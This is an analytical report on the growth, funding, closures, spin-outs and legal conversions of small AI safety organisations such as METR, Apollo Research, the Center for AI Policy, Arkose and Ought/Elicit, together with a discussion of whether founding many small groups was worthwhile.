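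METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff in November 2026, not counting its leadership and policy staff. A year earlier, McAleese estimated that it had 31 full-time-equivalent staff. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, but METR reports that in the spring of 2026 it hired researchers, took on some of its contractors full-time and found an experienced chief operating officer. The technical staff listed include Ajeya Cotra, formerly a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. When a group hires people like her, the rest of the field loses some of what the group gains.

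METR also has enough money to keep going for at least the next year or two. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer. At Hobbhahn's highest budget figure of $300,000 per person per year, the 32 named staff would cost $9.6 million a year and the commitments would last more than seven years. The money will run out sooner because METR intends to expand, and its real costs may be higher.

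According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, FAR.AI was founded in July 2022 and had 12 staff and 13 papers by late 2023. Its staff page now lists at least 22 people. It announced its new funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, where it promised a technical governance division, programmes for more than 20 fellows a year, and a third annual Alignment Workshop, with events in new regions including Asia. Its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* listed three workshops for 2026, in London, Seoul and the San Francisco Bay Area.

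Goodfire's growth is clearer from its funding than from its staff numbers, and few companies raised nearly as much. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts nine investments in AI safety companies in the first five months of 2026, worth about $439 million. Goodfire and LMArena, which ranks AI models, raised $150 million each, together about two-thirds of the total. New Market Pitch sells market reports and uses its own definition of the market, so the exact share means little, but most of the money clearly went to very few companies.

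These four groups did not share a legal form. METR relies on donations, Goodfire on investors, and Apollo left its charity sponsor to become a company. All four raised a lot of money, partly because they grew, but money alone was not enough. Conjecture had $25 million from investors, yet McAleese gives it only ten FTEs in 2025. Working on something that governments and AI companies wanted probably helped METR and Apollo. But politicians also wanted advice on AI, and the AI Policy Institute, which set out to provide it, has one FTE.

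Apollo and Cadenza Labs make a closer comparison, since both came out of the MATS programme of winter 2022–23. Apollo soon had about $2.75 million, while Cadenza was still looking for money. In 2025 McAleese listed Apollo with 19 full-time-equivalent staff and Cadenza with three. Funding is an obvious explanation for the difference in size, but donors may have chosen Apollo because they saw a stronger team or a more urgent problem, and those qualities could also explain its growth.

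The sample is too small to show how many of the groups lasted. Only Apollo and FAR.AI have dated staff counts from before 2024 to compare with later ones, and both are prominent groups with good news to report. A proper test would compare the staff counts of every group, including those that closed, one year and three years after founding. Grant databases could provide the list of groups, because funders recorded who received money before anyone knew which groups would last.

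## Why some groups closed

When a group closes, its founders and staff usually say that the money ran out, but they disagree about why. The group may have achieved too little for what it cost. Funders may have set their standards too high or never explained them to applicants. Or the field may have had so few large donors that one refusal, or even one late answer, could force a group to close.

If a group was ineffective, a funder who had looked closely should be able to name its failings. If donors set the bar too high, they must have turned down good work while they still had money to give. If there were too few donors, a group could fail for reasons unrelated to its work. Three closures have first-hand accounts detailed enough to compare with these explanations: AI Safety Support in 2023, and the Center for AI Policy and Arkose in 2025. Some closures had other causes. Oxford's Future of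 Humanity Institute, for instance, closed in 2024 after a conflict with the university.

### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to work in the field but knew nobody in it. It ran online discussion days, a mentorship programme and a Slack workspace, kept a list of resources, and offered free health coaching. It was also the fiscal sponsor for other people's projects. The group said it started in May 2020 and incorporated in Australia that October, so it predates the wave and doesn't belong in the survival figures for groups founded from 2022 to 2024. It did, however, depend on the same donors as those groups.

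*AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a short reference entry, lists the grants the organisation had received by July 2022: $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds. If it received nothing else, it had about $130,000 for each year it existed, enough to pay for one person and perhaps part of another by Hobbhahn's estimate of costs. Nearly half of the money came from the Future Fund, which no longer existed after November 2022.

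Its director, JJ Hepburn, announced the closure on 30 July 2023, according to *AI Safety Support*. Hepburn called it an indefinite pause and said that lack of money was only part of the reason. One commenter on the announcement thought it was the whole reason, because people who aren't paid tend to leave. Hepburn then confirmed both a shortage of money and burnout, and by that time no longer wanted to run the project even with full funding.

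The two causes are hard to separate. The group ran out of money while waiting for an answer to its application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Months without a decision or a secure salary may have contributed to the burnout, and a prompt grant might have prevented some of it. But a grant in July 2023 would have come too late to keep Hepburn.

A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was itself short of money and had therefore not yet decided on the application. Hepburn reasoned that the fund would already have rejected an application below its normal bar. This is plausible, though a fund with little money might also put off a borderline case.

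The delay did further damage. A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had spoken to a donor who could have funded the whole group for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not made a decision, and assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must have concerns about the group. If Hepburn had known that the fund was short of money, the donor might have helped the group, the fund or both. The closure is good evidence that the field had too few independent donors, since this one mistook a fund's shortage of money for a judgement about quality.

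### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a small government office to block a system if the audit was inadequate. CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Much of that team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires the following winter, and it did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025.

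In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, made a last public appeal for money. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's costs. He reported 406 meetings with congressional staff, 20 events and 46 press appearances in under two years. Three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, such as one giving a safety office more power. CAIP had also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

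These claims are hard to assess from outside. Green-Lowe did not name the three offices, because that would have broken Washington custom. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He also described meeting most of the House and Senate staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. But 406 meetings over eight quarters is about 51 a quarter, so either fewer than about 100 people were responsible for AI policy in a Congress of 535 members, or his description was true only after CAIP had grown.

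Tristan Williams, a research fellow at CAIP, was more cautious. After it closed, he wrote that nobody really knew how much it had achieved. He thought much of its value lay in relationships that would have mattered later, when Congress was ready to act. Green-Lowe gave a similar reason for continuing. He believed that Congress had been alarmed about AI in the spring of 2023 but safety advocates had neither a bill nor a network of contacts to offer, and he wanted to have both ready for the next opportunity. If no such opportunity came while CAIP existed, even well-run meetings would have achieved little. Funders therefore had to judge CAIP more by its staff and their plans than by its results.

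Williams also described problems inside CAIP. Several people told him that its worst mistake was hiring too quickly. Some employees did not suit their roles, and the team lacked some skills, including technical expertise. A reorganisation helped, but some people remained in posts that didn't match their backgrounds. CAIP also had no clear direction, so staff developed different ideas about how it should pursue its aims. Williams thought this contributed to the early departure of two founding members.

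Thomas Larsen, a CAIP co-founder, left in the spring of 2024. CAIP's director believed that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought CAIP too weak to succeed in the time left, and preferred research and writing to the work CAIP needed. An outside observer guessed that donors had trusted Larsen and lost interest when he left. The director at first called the departure one of several possible factors. He later agreed that it was the main reason CAIP lost its funding, and blamed donors for giving it so much weight.

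The timing partly supports this. In 2024, according to Green-Lowe, several donors promised six-figure sums after a single half-hour video call, and finding a new employee took about 80 times as long as raising the money for that person's salary. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Donors who decide after half an hour are probably relying on the people involved or their reputation, both of which can change quickly. But Larsen had already left for most of 2024, so donors either reacted slowly or had other reasons for giving less.

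Green-Lowe named eight parties that CAIP had asked for funding without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the LTFF and JueYan Zhang. He had also considered and rejected a smaller CAIP. Two lobbyists already had to cover every member of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and he thought they needed the support of researchers, organisers and a communications director. Ruling out a smaller organisation made CAIP harder to rescue. An individual donor gave $10,000 in response to the appeal, which paid for just over two days of work. CAIP stopped work soon afterwards, though it kept its website and legal existence in case it received funding later.

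### How much money goes to advocacy

Williams thought funders had treated advocacy as a whole badly. He estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, chiefly lobbying by 501(c)(4) non-profits. His initial estimate from published grants was below 2%, but he raised it because some donors don't publish political grants, and gave a range of 1 to 15% with 90% confidence. Someone familiar with AI safety funding suggested 2.5%.

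He also estimated total spending on AI safety at $400 million to $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million. The table shows his figures multiplied together.

| | Total spending | Share for direct advocacy | Money for direct advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest figures | $400 million | 1% | $4 million |
| Best guesses | $800 million | 2.5% | $20 million |
| Highest figures | $2 billion | 15% | $300 million |

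The highest result is 75 times the lowest, so "less than 3%" is one guess from a very wide range. The best guess may also be too low, since the MATS contractor's guess for Americans for Responsible Innovation alone was over $20 million a year. That organisation also employs policy researchers and may have grown since Williams wrote, so both guesses could be right, but only if lobbying is a modest part of its budget.

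CAIP's director counted people instead of money, using websites and LinkedIn. He found 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Advocates were about 22% of his count, which is consistent with Williams's 3% because Williams also included the much larger sums spent on technical research. The director left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. He did not publish his list of people, and he had to guess how to divide those who did both kinds of work.

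He argued that the ratio should be reversed. In his example, a crew of 1,000 builders can make good use of a surveyor, but a crew of two should spend its time building. Research on AI policy helps only if somebody turns it into a bill and persuades politicians to pass it, so he thought more researchers were of little use with so few advocates. In 2024 and 2025 he had met congressional staff who did not know that existing laws failed to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, or what a data centre was. This is good evidence that basic explanations were scarce in Congress, but weaker evidence for any particular ratio. Researchers can discover that a popular policy would do harm, and without that research a larger group of advocates could end up promoting it.

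### Why funders were wary

When Williams began writing about CAIP, he believed that funders were broadly against advocacy. By the end he thought that few opposed it entirely but that many demanded much more of an advocacy group than of a research group. A bad paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, but a bad lobbying campaign can make AI safety a partisan cause or help pass a poor law that Congress then leaves in place for decades.

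Williams answered that AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and that careful advocates might reduce polarisation. CAIP had tried to avoid taking sides by working with both parties. In April 2025 it revised its model bill to rely more on private auditors, which it hoped Republicans would prefer. Williams also suggested that a bill could include an expiry date, to prevent a flawed law from becoming permanent. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if the people lobbying have good political judgement, and Open Philanthropy doubted that CAIP did.

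Some funders also worried that one group's meetings would use up the time politicians had for AI safety. Williams thought meetings were more likely to increase that time, because a staffer who became interested would agree to more of them. Yet CAIP's director estimated that an average congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single half-hour meeting with CAIP could use all of it. The concern is weaker for staff who specialise in technology, whom CAIP met most often.

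Lobbying money was scarce for legal reasons too. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, which puts off some donors, and many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money set aside for charity) cannot easily give to one. Critics of the funders also suspected that large donors who had investments in AI companies, or friends with such investments, preferred groups that would not slow those companies down. No one has produced evidence that this affected CAIP's applications, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, supported CAIP.

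Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, it had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation for both its lobbying and its charitable work. That group employed people with long policymaking experience and worked on AI's present harms as well as its catastrophic risks. CAIP had begun with volunteers and openly asked for strict laws to prevent catastrophe. Open Philanthropy may have preferred the larger group's competence, its more moderate message or both. Williams considered the lack of a group with CAIP's message a serious loss and hoped someone would found a replacement.

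### Arkose

Arkose tried to persuade experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers to work on AI safety, a field short of senior people. In its closing announcement, Arkose reported individual calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It had found 179 of them by writing to people who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Staff explained the risks from AI, suggested research topics that fitted the person's expertise, and put some people in touch with one of 41 expert advisers.

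Arkose's main result was that 78% of respondents said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% of the 311 participants answered the question, about 162 people, of whom about 126 said yes. The share of all participants is 41% if everyone who did not answer is counted as a no, and 88% if they are all counted as a yes. The true figure is probably somewhere between, since people who found the call useful had more reason to reply.

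Participants answered immediately after the call, so they could report only what they intended to do. A better sign of commitment is that 114 of them (37%) set goals and agreed to let Arkose check on their progress. Arkose also surveyed people six months later, but it would not publish individual career changes, to protect participants' privacy, and its announcement did not include its costs. Without this information, an outsider can't compare Arkose with a training programme such as MATS, which spends far more on each person but keeps them for months.

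Over its last year Arkose applied to every major funder that supported field-building and to several smaller ones. It received very little feedback and often none. Its staff could only guess why funders had refused. They thought funders might worry that approaching senior researchers clumsily would put them off AI safety for good. With little money left and no idea what funders wanted, they decided to close instead of redesigning the whole organisation.

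Arkose's closure is consistent with all three explanations. Funders may have thought its results were weak, liked its work but preferred to fund something else, or relied on each other's opinions. No public record from the funders shows which explanation is correct.

### What funders said when they refused

CAIP received more explanation than Arkose did. In his May appeal, Green-Lowe wrote that none of those who had turned CAIP down had offered any specific criticism. In June he published several of their replies, and Open Philanthropy's included specific criticism, though the email is undated and may have arrived after the May appeal. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker respected CAIP's policy work and considered its lobbying record better than expected, but doubted CAIP's political skill and thought the record still too weak for the "especially high bar" that Open Philanthropy applied to lobbying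 groups.

The other replies were less informative:

- Longview thought CAIP was doing good work but had found more promising AI policy groups than its donors could fund.
- The LTFF sent a standard rejection in 2024 and said it had too many applications to give reasons. One of its managers later explained that he feared CAIP was confusing unreliable AI with AI that could kill everyone.
- An adviser to SFF, which had supported CAIP before, wrote that he or she had mainly relied on the opinions of people in Washington.

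CAIP's director complained that none of the funders had given him a score or a target. He had spent five years helping about 30 American counties distribute grants for homelessness services, and those applicants knew in advance how many points each result would earn. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar criteria, though they could still overrule the total score if they explained why. If he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have changed CAIP's work or refused the job.

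Grantmakers had reasons to resist a points system, which would make their decisions easier to predict but not necessarily better. One worried that if funders counted meetings, lobbyists would arrange hundreds of useless ones. The director replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings. An LTFF manager had once favoured estimating how much each grant would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but came to think that such estimates were too difficult and that funders had to rely on judgement. This objection is stronger, because no one can observe how much a conversation in Congress lowers the risk from AI in the way that a county can count the people a shelter houses.

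The LTFF at one time scored applications from −5 to +5 and normally funded those averaging at least 2 to 2.5, but it raised the threshold to 2.9 when money was short. An applicant who scored 2.7 would have had good reason to try elsewhere, while one who scored −1 should probably have changed the plan. Neither could tell from a standard rejection which to do. But a funder can explain a refusal without a points system. Beyond the rejection itself, AI Safety Support needed to know only that the fund was short of money.

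Grantmakers' shortage of staff time was part of the problem. The LTFF relied on part-time managers, one of whom argued that few capable people wanted to assess grants full-time. More money did not solve this. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff wrote that they had closed an open call for proposals because they lacked the capacity to run it alongside their own search for founders. An organisation in Arkose's position might now find more money available but still struggle to get an explanation.

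### Comparing the closures

All three groups depended on donations, and none had an obvious way to charge the people it helped. Two did field-building and one lobbied. There is no comparable first-hand account of a technical research group from the wave closing for lack of money. This might mean that funders preferred research, as Williams believed, but three cases are too few to show this. People who run advocacy and field-building groups may also be more inclined to explain publicly why they closed.

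A general shortage of money can explain only the first closure. AI Safety Support ran out of money in the summer of 2023, during the shortage that followed the collapse of FTX. CAIP and Arkose closed in 2025, when AI safety donations were rising steeply. CAIP's annual budget of $1.6 million was about 0.4% of the $409 million that Manifund records for Coefficient Giving that year. Money for lobbying was harder to find, but the largest funder had considered CAIP and decided not to support it.

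The refusals are also weaker evidence of poor quality than they would be if each donor had examined the group independently. Some of the eight donors who turned down CAIP told its director that they were acting on what third parties had said. The adviser to SFF had relied on people in Washington, and the donor interested in AI Safety Support had waited for the LTFF. One well-placed critic, or one fund short of cash, could therefore influence several decisions.

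Many groups faced the same difficulties and survived. Apart Research also had to raise money at the last minute, and its staff complained of limited engagement and shallow reviews from Open Philanthropy, yet it was still operating in 2026. Silence from funders therefore cannot by itself explain why Arkose closed and Apart did not. A fair comparison would need both groups' applications and the funders' notes.

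Former staff know what their group did, but usually not why funders turned it down. They may also want something from readers. CAIP's director was asking for donations when he listed its achievements, and Williams wanted people to fund or found a successor. Funders have interests too, since few would readily admit to rejecting a good group on hearsay. Williams did more than most to hear both sides. While drafting his account, he spoke to people familiar with the funders, and several told him that CAIP's own shortcomings had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. He still thought the funders' bar was too high, but he blamed CAIP's mistakes more than he had at first.

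## Groups that split off, merged or changed legal form

When groups merge or split off, a list of organisations can change even though no group has closed and no one has started new work. Timaeus is no longer a separate group because it merged with Resolution. METR became an independent organisation in 2023, but its team had been testing models since 2022. The table lists four such changes and what usually follows from each.

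| Change | Staff | Money and other assets | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-out: a project leaves its host | Move together to the new body | Go with the project, by agreement with the host | Usually stays the same, under a new board |
| Merger: two groups become one | Form one team, often with one director | Both groups pool what they have | Two research agendas share one budget |
| Acquisition: a larger body buys a group | Join the buyer or leave | Pass to the buyer, which pays the owners | The buyer decides |
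| Conversion: a charity's work moves into a company | Mostly move to the company | The charity sells them to the company | The company may keep the charity's aims, but investors also expect a return |

Converting a charity into a company is the most complicated of these changes, because a charity has no owners and its founders can't simply change its status. They usually set up a new company, which then buys the charity's intellectual property, such as its software and research. American law forbids a charity to transfer assets to insiders below market value, so the charity and the new company often hire an outside valuer.

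AI safety charities that convert to companies have tended to become public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Directors of a PBC must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so donors to the original charity have little power to enforce it.

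### METR and the Safe AI Forum

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). On 19 September 2023 it announced that it would leave ARC within months, and on 4 December it took its present name. METR described the move as the end of an "incubation period" at ARC. The two teams also did different work. ARC was looking for a way to align future AI systems with human interests, while ARC Evals tested existing ones.

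METR soon outgrew ARC, which had hosted it as a project. LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an entry last edited in December 2024, lists three researchers and one operations manager at ARC, while METR had about 31 staff in 2025. ARC may have been even smaller, because one of the three researchers listed was Paul Christiano, who had already gone to the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2026 he published a post titled "Returning to ARC".

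METR split off from its parent organisation and set up its own management. If it had stayed, a handful of researchers would have been legally responsible for an organisation several times their size. In April 2024 Emma Abele became executive director, and Beth Barnes, who had started the project, became head of research. That October METR announced funding through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support large charitable projects.

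The Safe AI Forum left FAR.AI more slowly. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries to discuss extreme risks. FAR.AI became its fiscal sponsor in 2023, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) credits the host with institutional and strategic expertise that helped the project build capacity. Both organisations had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. They began transferring the Forum's activities to it once it had its own charitable status, and announced in May 2025 that the transfer was complete.

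FAR.AI wrote that independence would let the Forum take on new projects, but named nothing that the old arrangement had prevented. The split looks like the planned end of a sponsorship, and there is no sign of a quarrel. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

Leaving a sponsor can take much longer than founders expect. Apollo Research planned to leave its sponsor within a year, but still had one in January 2026. When a project does leave its host, the count of organisations rises by one even if nobody new has joined the field.

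### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a charity formed in 2016, aimed to use machine learning to help people reason well. It changed direction several times, at one point running a prediction market, before settling on Elicit, a tool that finds academic papers and extracts information from them.

In September 2023 Ought, a charity, sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation named after Ought's product, Elicit, and most of its staff moved there. Ought (2023) explained that a company could raise more money to develop the product, and that the charity would hold a stake that might become valuable. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made a profit.

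Elicit announced $9 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Fifty Years, nearly three times the most Ought had spent in a year. In early 2025 it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. It reported more than 200,000 users a month at the first announcement and more than 400,000 at the second.

*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor, objects that Elicit was "a for-profit built on research that a non-profit's donors paid for". It compares Elicit to OpenAI, which also began as a non-profit, and asks how donors to Ought, the original non-profit, felt.

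Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, replied that they were probably pleased. He estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million in its lifetime and recovered $8 million by selling its shares in Elicit. Ought could now spend that money on its mission, and had recently given perhaps $1 million to Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum. He also thought that Elicit did good by helping people to reason better. He disclosed that he was friends with Elicit's co-founders.

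The charity's tax filings, summarised in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* and Siviq's *Ought Inc*, allow a check on his figures.

| Ought's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Donations received up to February 2024 | $14.6 million |
| Spending up to February 2024 | $10.1 million |
| Net assets, February 2023 | $5.7 million |
| Net assets, February 2024 | $2.0 million |
| Income, year to February 2025 | $8.2 million |
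| Spending, year to February 2025 | $44,000 |
| Net assets, February 2025 | $10.1 million |

Chen's estimate of Ought's spending is right. His $8 million figure is also plausible, because Ought received $8.2 million in a year when it had almost stopped operating. The summaries don't show the source of that income, but it was most likely a sale of shares.

He slightly overstated this by calling it "almost all" of the money. Donors had given $14.6 million, and Ought held about 69% of that amount in February 2025. This is still an unusually good result, since most charities spend their donations and get nothing back.

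Ought's net assets fell by $3.75 million in the year of the sale, but its spending exceeded its income by only $0.25 million. The other $3.5 million of the fall is unexplained. Ought may have invested cash in Elicit in return for shares, or returned money to FTX's bankruptcy estate. The FTX Future Fund's $5 million grant for Elicit almost exactly matches the donations Ought received in the year to February 2023.

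That grant weakens the contractor's complaint, because about a third of Ought's funding probably came from a donor that wanted Elicit built. Earlier donors who thought they were paying for alignment research have a stronger case. None of the recovered money went back to them, and whether it still serves their purpose depends on how Ought's board uses it.

It is harder to tell whether Elicit paid enough. Ought's board members, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, stated that none of them had a conflict of interest. They took legal advice and used an independent valuation. However, according to Ought's filing for the year to February 2023, as shown on Siviq, its only legal member was its chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller. He alone could elect directors, and he had the right to vote on a sale of substantially all of Ought's assets.

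Stuhlmüller stepped down as Ought's chief executive in August 2023 and went on to run Elicit. He may also have given up his membership of Ought. If he still had his powers as a member that September, Ought's directors were selling to a company whose head could replace them.

Neither side announced the price or the size of Ought's stake. If Ought sold all its shares at the 2025 valuation, $8 million would have been about 8% of the company. That share seems low for the charity that had paid for Elicit's early development, but it may reflect dilution of earlier shareholders in later investment rounds and the uncertainty in 2023 about whether Elicit would succeed.

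### Apollo Research and Luthien

Apollo Research, one of the best-known groups in the wave, announced on 20 January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It wanted to sell safety tools and expected demand for them to grow as AI spread through the economy. It thought a non-profit would struggle to meet that demand. Its founders had said publicly since 2023 that they might make this change.

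Apollo's method closely resembled Ought's. An outside firm valued the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the non-profit at that price. Fifty Years, which had led Elicit's first investment round, also led Apollo's, though Apollo did not publish the amount. Apollo had not yet decided what to do with the non-profit, but promised to spend its remaining funds on the original mission, perhaps by supporting other people's work on evaluations.

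Apollo's main protection against commercial pressure is a "mission seat" on its board. Its holder must be independent of both the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting AI progress, was the first to hold it. The board had three members at the time, so the other two could outvote him. Apollo plans to add a second mission seat if the board grows to six, which would still leave the mission directors in a minority. It was also working on further safeguards.

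Apollo tests the models of companies that might buy its products, and its founders had once worried about perverse incentives of this kind. In 2026 it set up its product team separately from its research team and expected donors to keep paying for its policy work and part of its research. This should weaken those incentives, but both teams belong to the same company, and Apollo could still lose a customer over a harsh report.

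Apollo continued its public work after the conversion. In September 2026 Hobbhahn told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and Apollo published principles for evaluators who work inside AI companies, calling for public reports of their findings. It also offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. Stricter evaluation would serve Apollo's mission and also bring it more business. Eight months is too short to show how the company would behave if its mission and its income seriously conflicted.

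METR, also an evaluator, raised a large sum as a non-profit. Apollo's wish to develop commercial products is therefore a stronger reason for its conversion than the need to raise a large sum, because investors are more willing than donors to fund such products.

Luthien, a much smaller group working on the safety of coding agents, became a for-profit company at about the same time, for more immediate reasons. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco accelerator that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profit companies. Luthien also complained that grants came too slowly for a fast-moving market, and it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to make donations to it tax-deductible. It dealt with each existing funder separately.

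Luthien cited Apollo as a model but has weaker safeguards. Its charter allows a director chosen by a body that protects the mission, but the founders put off the appointment without setting a deadline. They kept shares with seven times the usual votes, so together they can outvote everyone else as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. Their control protects the mission from investors only if they stay committed to it, as both have pledged to do.

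Luthien's founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the company when they set it up, so the non-profit had none to sell and there was no sale like Apollo's. This is simpler and cheaper than hiring a valuer. But if donors paid for any of the work behind that property, they have no independent valuation to show that the charity got a fair return.

### Mergers and acquisitions

Timaeus is the only one of the 24 groups whose outcomes the earlier table lists that is known to have merged. Others may have merged too, since many are known only from a directory entry, which could stay online after a group had joined another. Still, there are good reasons why two small groups might prefer to stay separate.

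One reason not to merge is that it saves small groups little money. If two five-person groups that each spend $1 million a year merged and eliminated one $100,000 salary, they would save about $130,000 including taxes and benefits, or 6.5% of their combined budget. Merging would not reduce a fiscal sponsor's fee, because the sponsor takes a percentage of the whole. The groups could save on rent without merging by taking desks in a shared office such as the London Initiative for Safe AI.

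A merger would take away some of the founders' freedom, because two research agendas would compete for the same money. One of the two directors would probably have to give up the top job. Magdalena Wache's objections to expanding existing organisations also apply to mergers.

Funding gives small groups another reason to stay separate. Two groups can submit two applications, and if a funder rejects one, the other group may still survive. After a merger, a single rejection could threaten every job in the combined group. However, a busy grantmaker would have only one proposal to read, and a larger group might find it easier to keep money in reserve. Funders could probably encourage mergers by promising not to reduce their total support, but that promise would be hard to keep for long.

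Legal form can also make mergers harder. A charity that absorbed a 501(c)(4) lobbying group would have to keep the lobbying within the limits for charities or run it through a separate body. A charity merging with a company would face the same questions about price that Ought did.

Coefficient Giving's award to Resolution was about a hundred times the two grants that Open Philanthropy had made to Timaeus. Joining Resolution could therefore give Timaeus's researchers resources that they would have struggled to raise alone. The merger looks more like a large organisation absorbing a small one than a union of equals.

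A company such as Goodfire has shareholders who can sell it to a buyer, while a charity can sell only its assets. A group that becomes a company can therefore be taken over later, including by a business whose models it tests. If an AI company bought Apollo, Apollo could no longer judge that company's models independently. Apollo's mission director could argue against such a sale, but he would need a second vote on the three-person board to stop it, unless Apollo's charter gives him a veto.

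## Whether founding more small groups was a good use of people and money

Few of the small groups seem to have merged, so donors kept paying for a separate director, board and fundraising effort at each. In September 2023, Hobbhahn argued that the field needed more such groups, and he listed and answered the objections he had already heard. Readers, including some grantmakers, raised others.

### Hobbhahn's case for more groups

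Hobbhahn accepted that it is normally wiser to join an existing organisation, learn from the people there and build something new inside it. He made an exception for AI safety because he thought so many capable people could find no place in the field. If a donor pays five of them to start a group and it fails, the field loses little, because without the group they would have contributed nothing to AI safety and some might have taken jobs making AI more capable. Afterwards they can use the experience they gained to apply to other safety groups. He thought this argument would hold even if more than half of the new groups failed.

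He also thought that nobody could tell in advance which researchers would matter most, so the field should support many of them. He knew many people who had never directed research but could, in his judgement, run a team of three to ten. He expected them to make mistakes, but he thought people could learn to lead by leading.

A more speculative argument for founding new groups was that existing organisations could not grow fast enough. The Manhattan Project needed about 130,000 people and the Apollo space programme about 400,000. If making AI safe is as hard, a field of 100 to 500 people would have to grow roughly a thousandfold. Hobbhahn wanted it to grow tenfold every two years, but thought a handful of existing organisations would need about four years to grow that much.

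The field has grown far more slowly. McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply that tenfold growth would take nearly seven years. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also doubtful, because most of the project's workers built and ran factories, and AI safety has no obvious equivalent to that work.

Hobbhahn suggested that large funders offer a standard "starter package" of $250,000 to $500,000, enough for five people to work together for six months. Fifty packages would have cost at most $25 million, 23% of what McAleese estimates all funders gave to AI safety in 2024. By 2026 the same sum was 2.5% of Coefficient Giving's expected grants alone, so funders could afford failures much more easily. How much work the field loses when a group fails depends on what its members would have done otherwise. If half of each team would have found useful safety work anyway, the field loses 15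 months of one person's work for every package that fails.

### The objections and his answers

Some people told Hobbhahn that the field lacked good research agendas, and people able to lead them, more than it lacked organisations. He replied that people usually develop an agenda through years of experience, after which a large AI company hires them and they rarely found an organisation. A new team could instead spend its first year repeating other researchers' experiments, extending them or taking on projects that established groups wanted to hand over. This is a sensible way for beginners to start, and repeating experiments is useful. But Apollo and Timaeus both launched with an agenda instead, so they are better evidence for waiting until someone has an idea.

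Beginners also need supervision, and experienced mentors were scarce. Many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had computing power, strong colleagues and high pay, and little reason to take on beginners. Hobbhahn expected new groups to produce mentors, because junior staff become senior with time and many newcomers had already managed people elsewhere. He may well be right over five years, but founding many groups at once could worsen the shortage in the first year, because founders who are raising money and hiring staff have less time to supervise anyone.

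Another objection was that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work, and they will find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn answered that a few hundred people were probably still too few, that nobody could reliably identify the exceptional ones early, and that even they do more with a team around them. He added that the same argument could justify stopping at any size, whether 500 people or a million. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field was already large enough, but it doesn't show that the extra people should work in separate groups. Existing organisations could instead hire them into the exceptional researchers' teams, though those organisations were finding it hard to grow.

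Every new group also needs its own accounts, payroll and contracts. Before he started Apollo, Hobbhahn worried that he would not find people to do this work, but he found plenty of good candidates, and fiscal sponsors could help as well. His experience settles the worry about finding staff. Small groups still duplicate each other's administration, although merging them would save little money. The bigger problem is probably the loss of the founder's time, because the person who understands the research best often has to write the grant applications.

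One reader thought small teams should work inside large organisations, under the full control of their leaders. The reader worried about leaks, conflicts between groups and the "unilateralist's curse", which is that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the risk is likely to take it. If several groups make a discovery that would be dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 23% with five groups and 91% with 47. But having more groups helps with model evaluation, because only one needs to notice that a model is dangerous.

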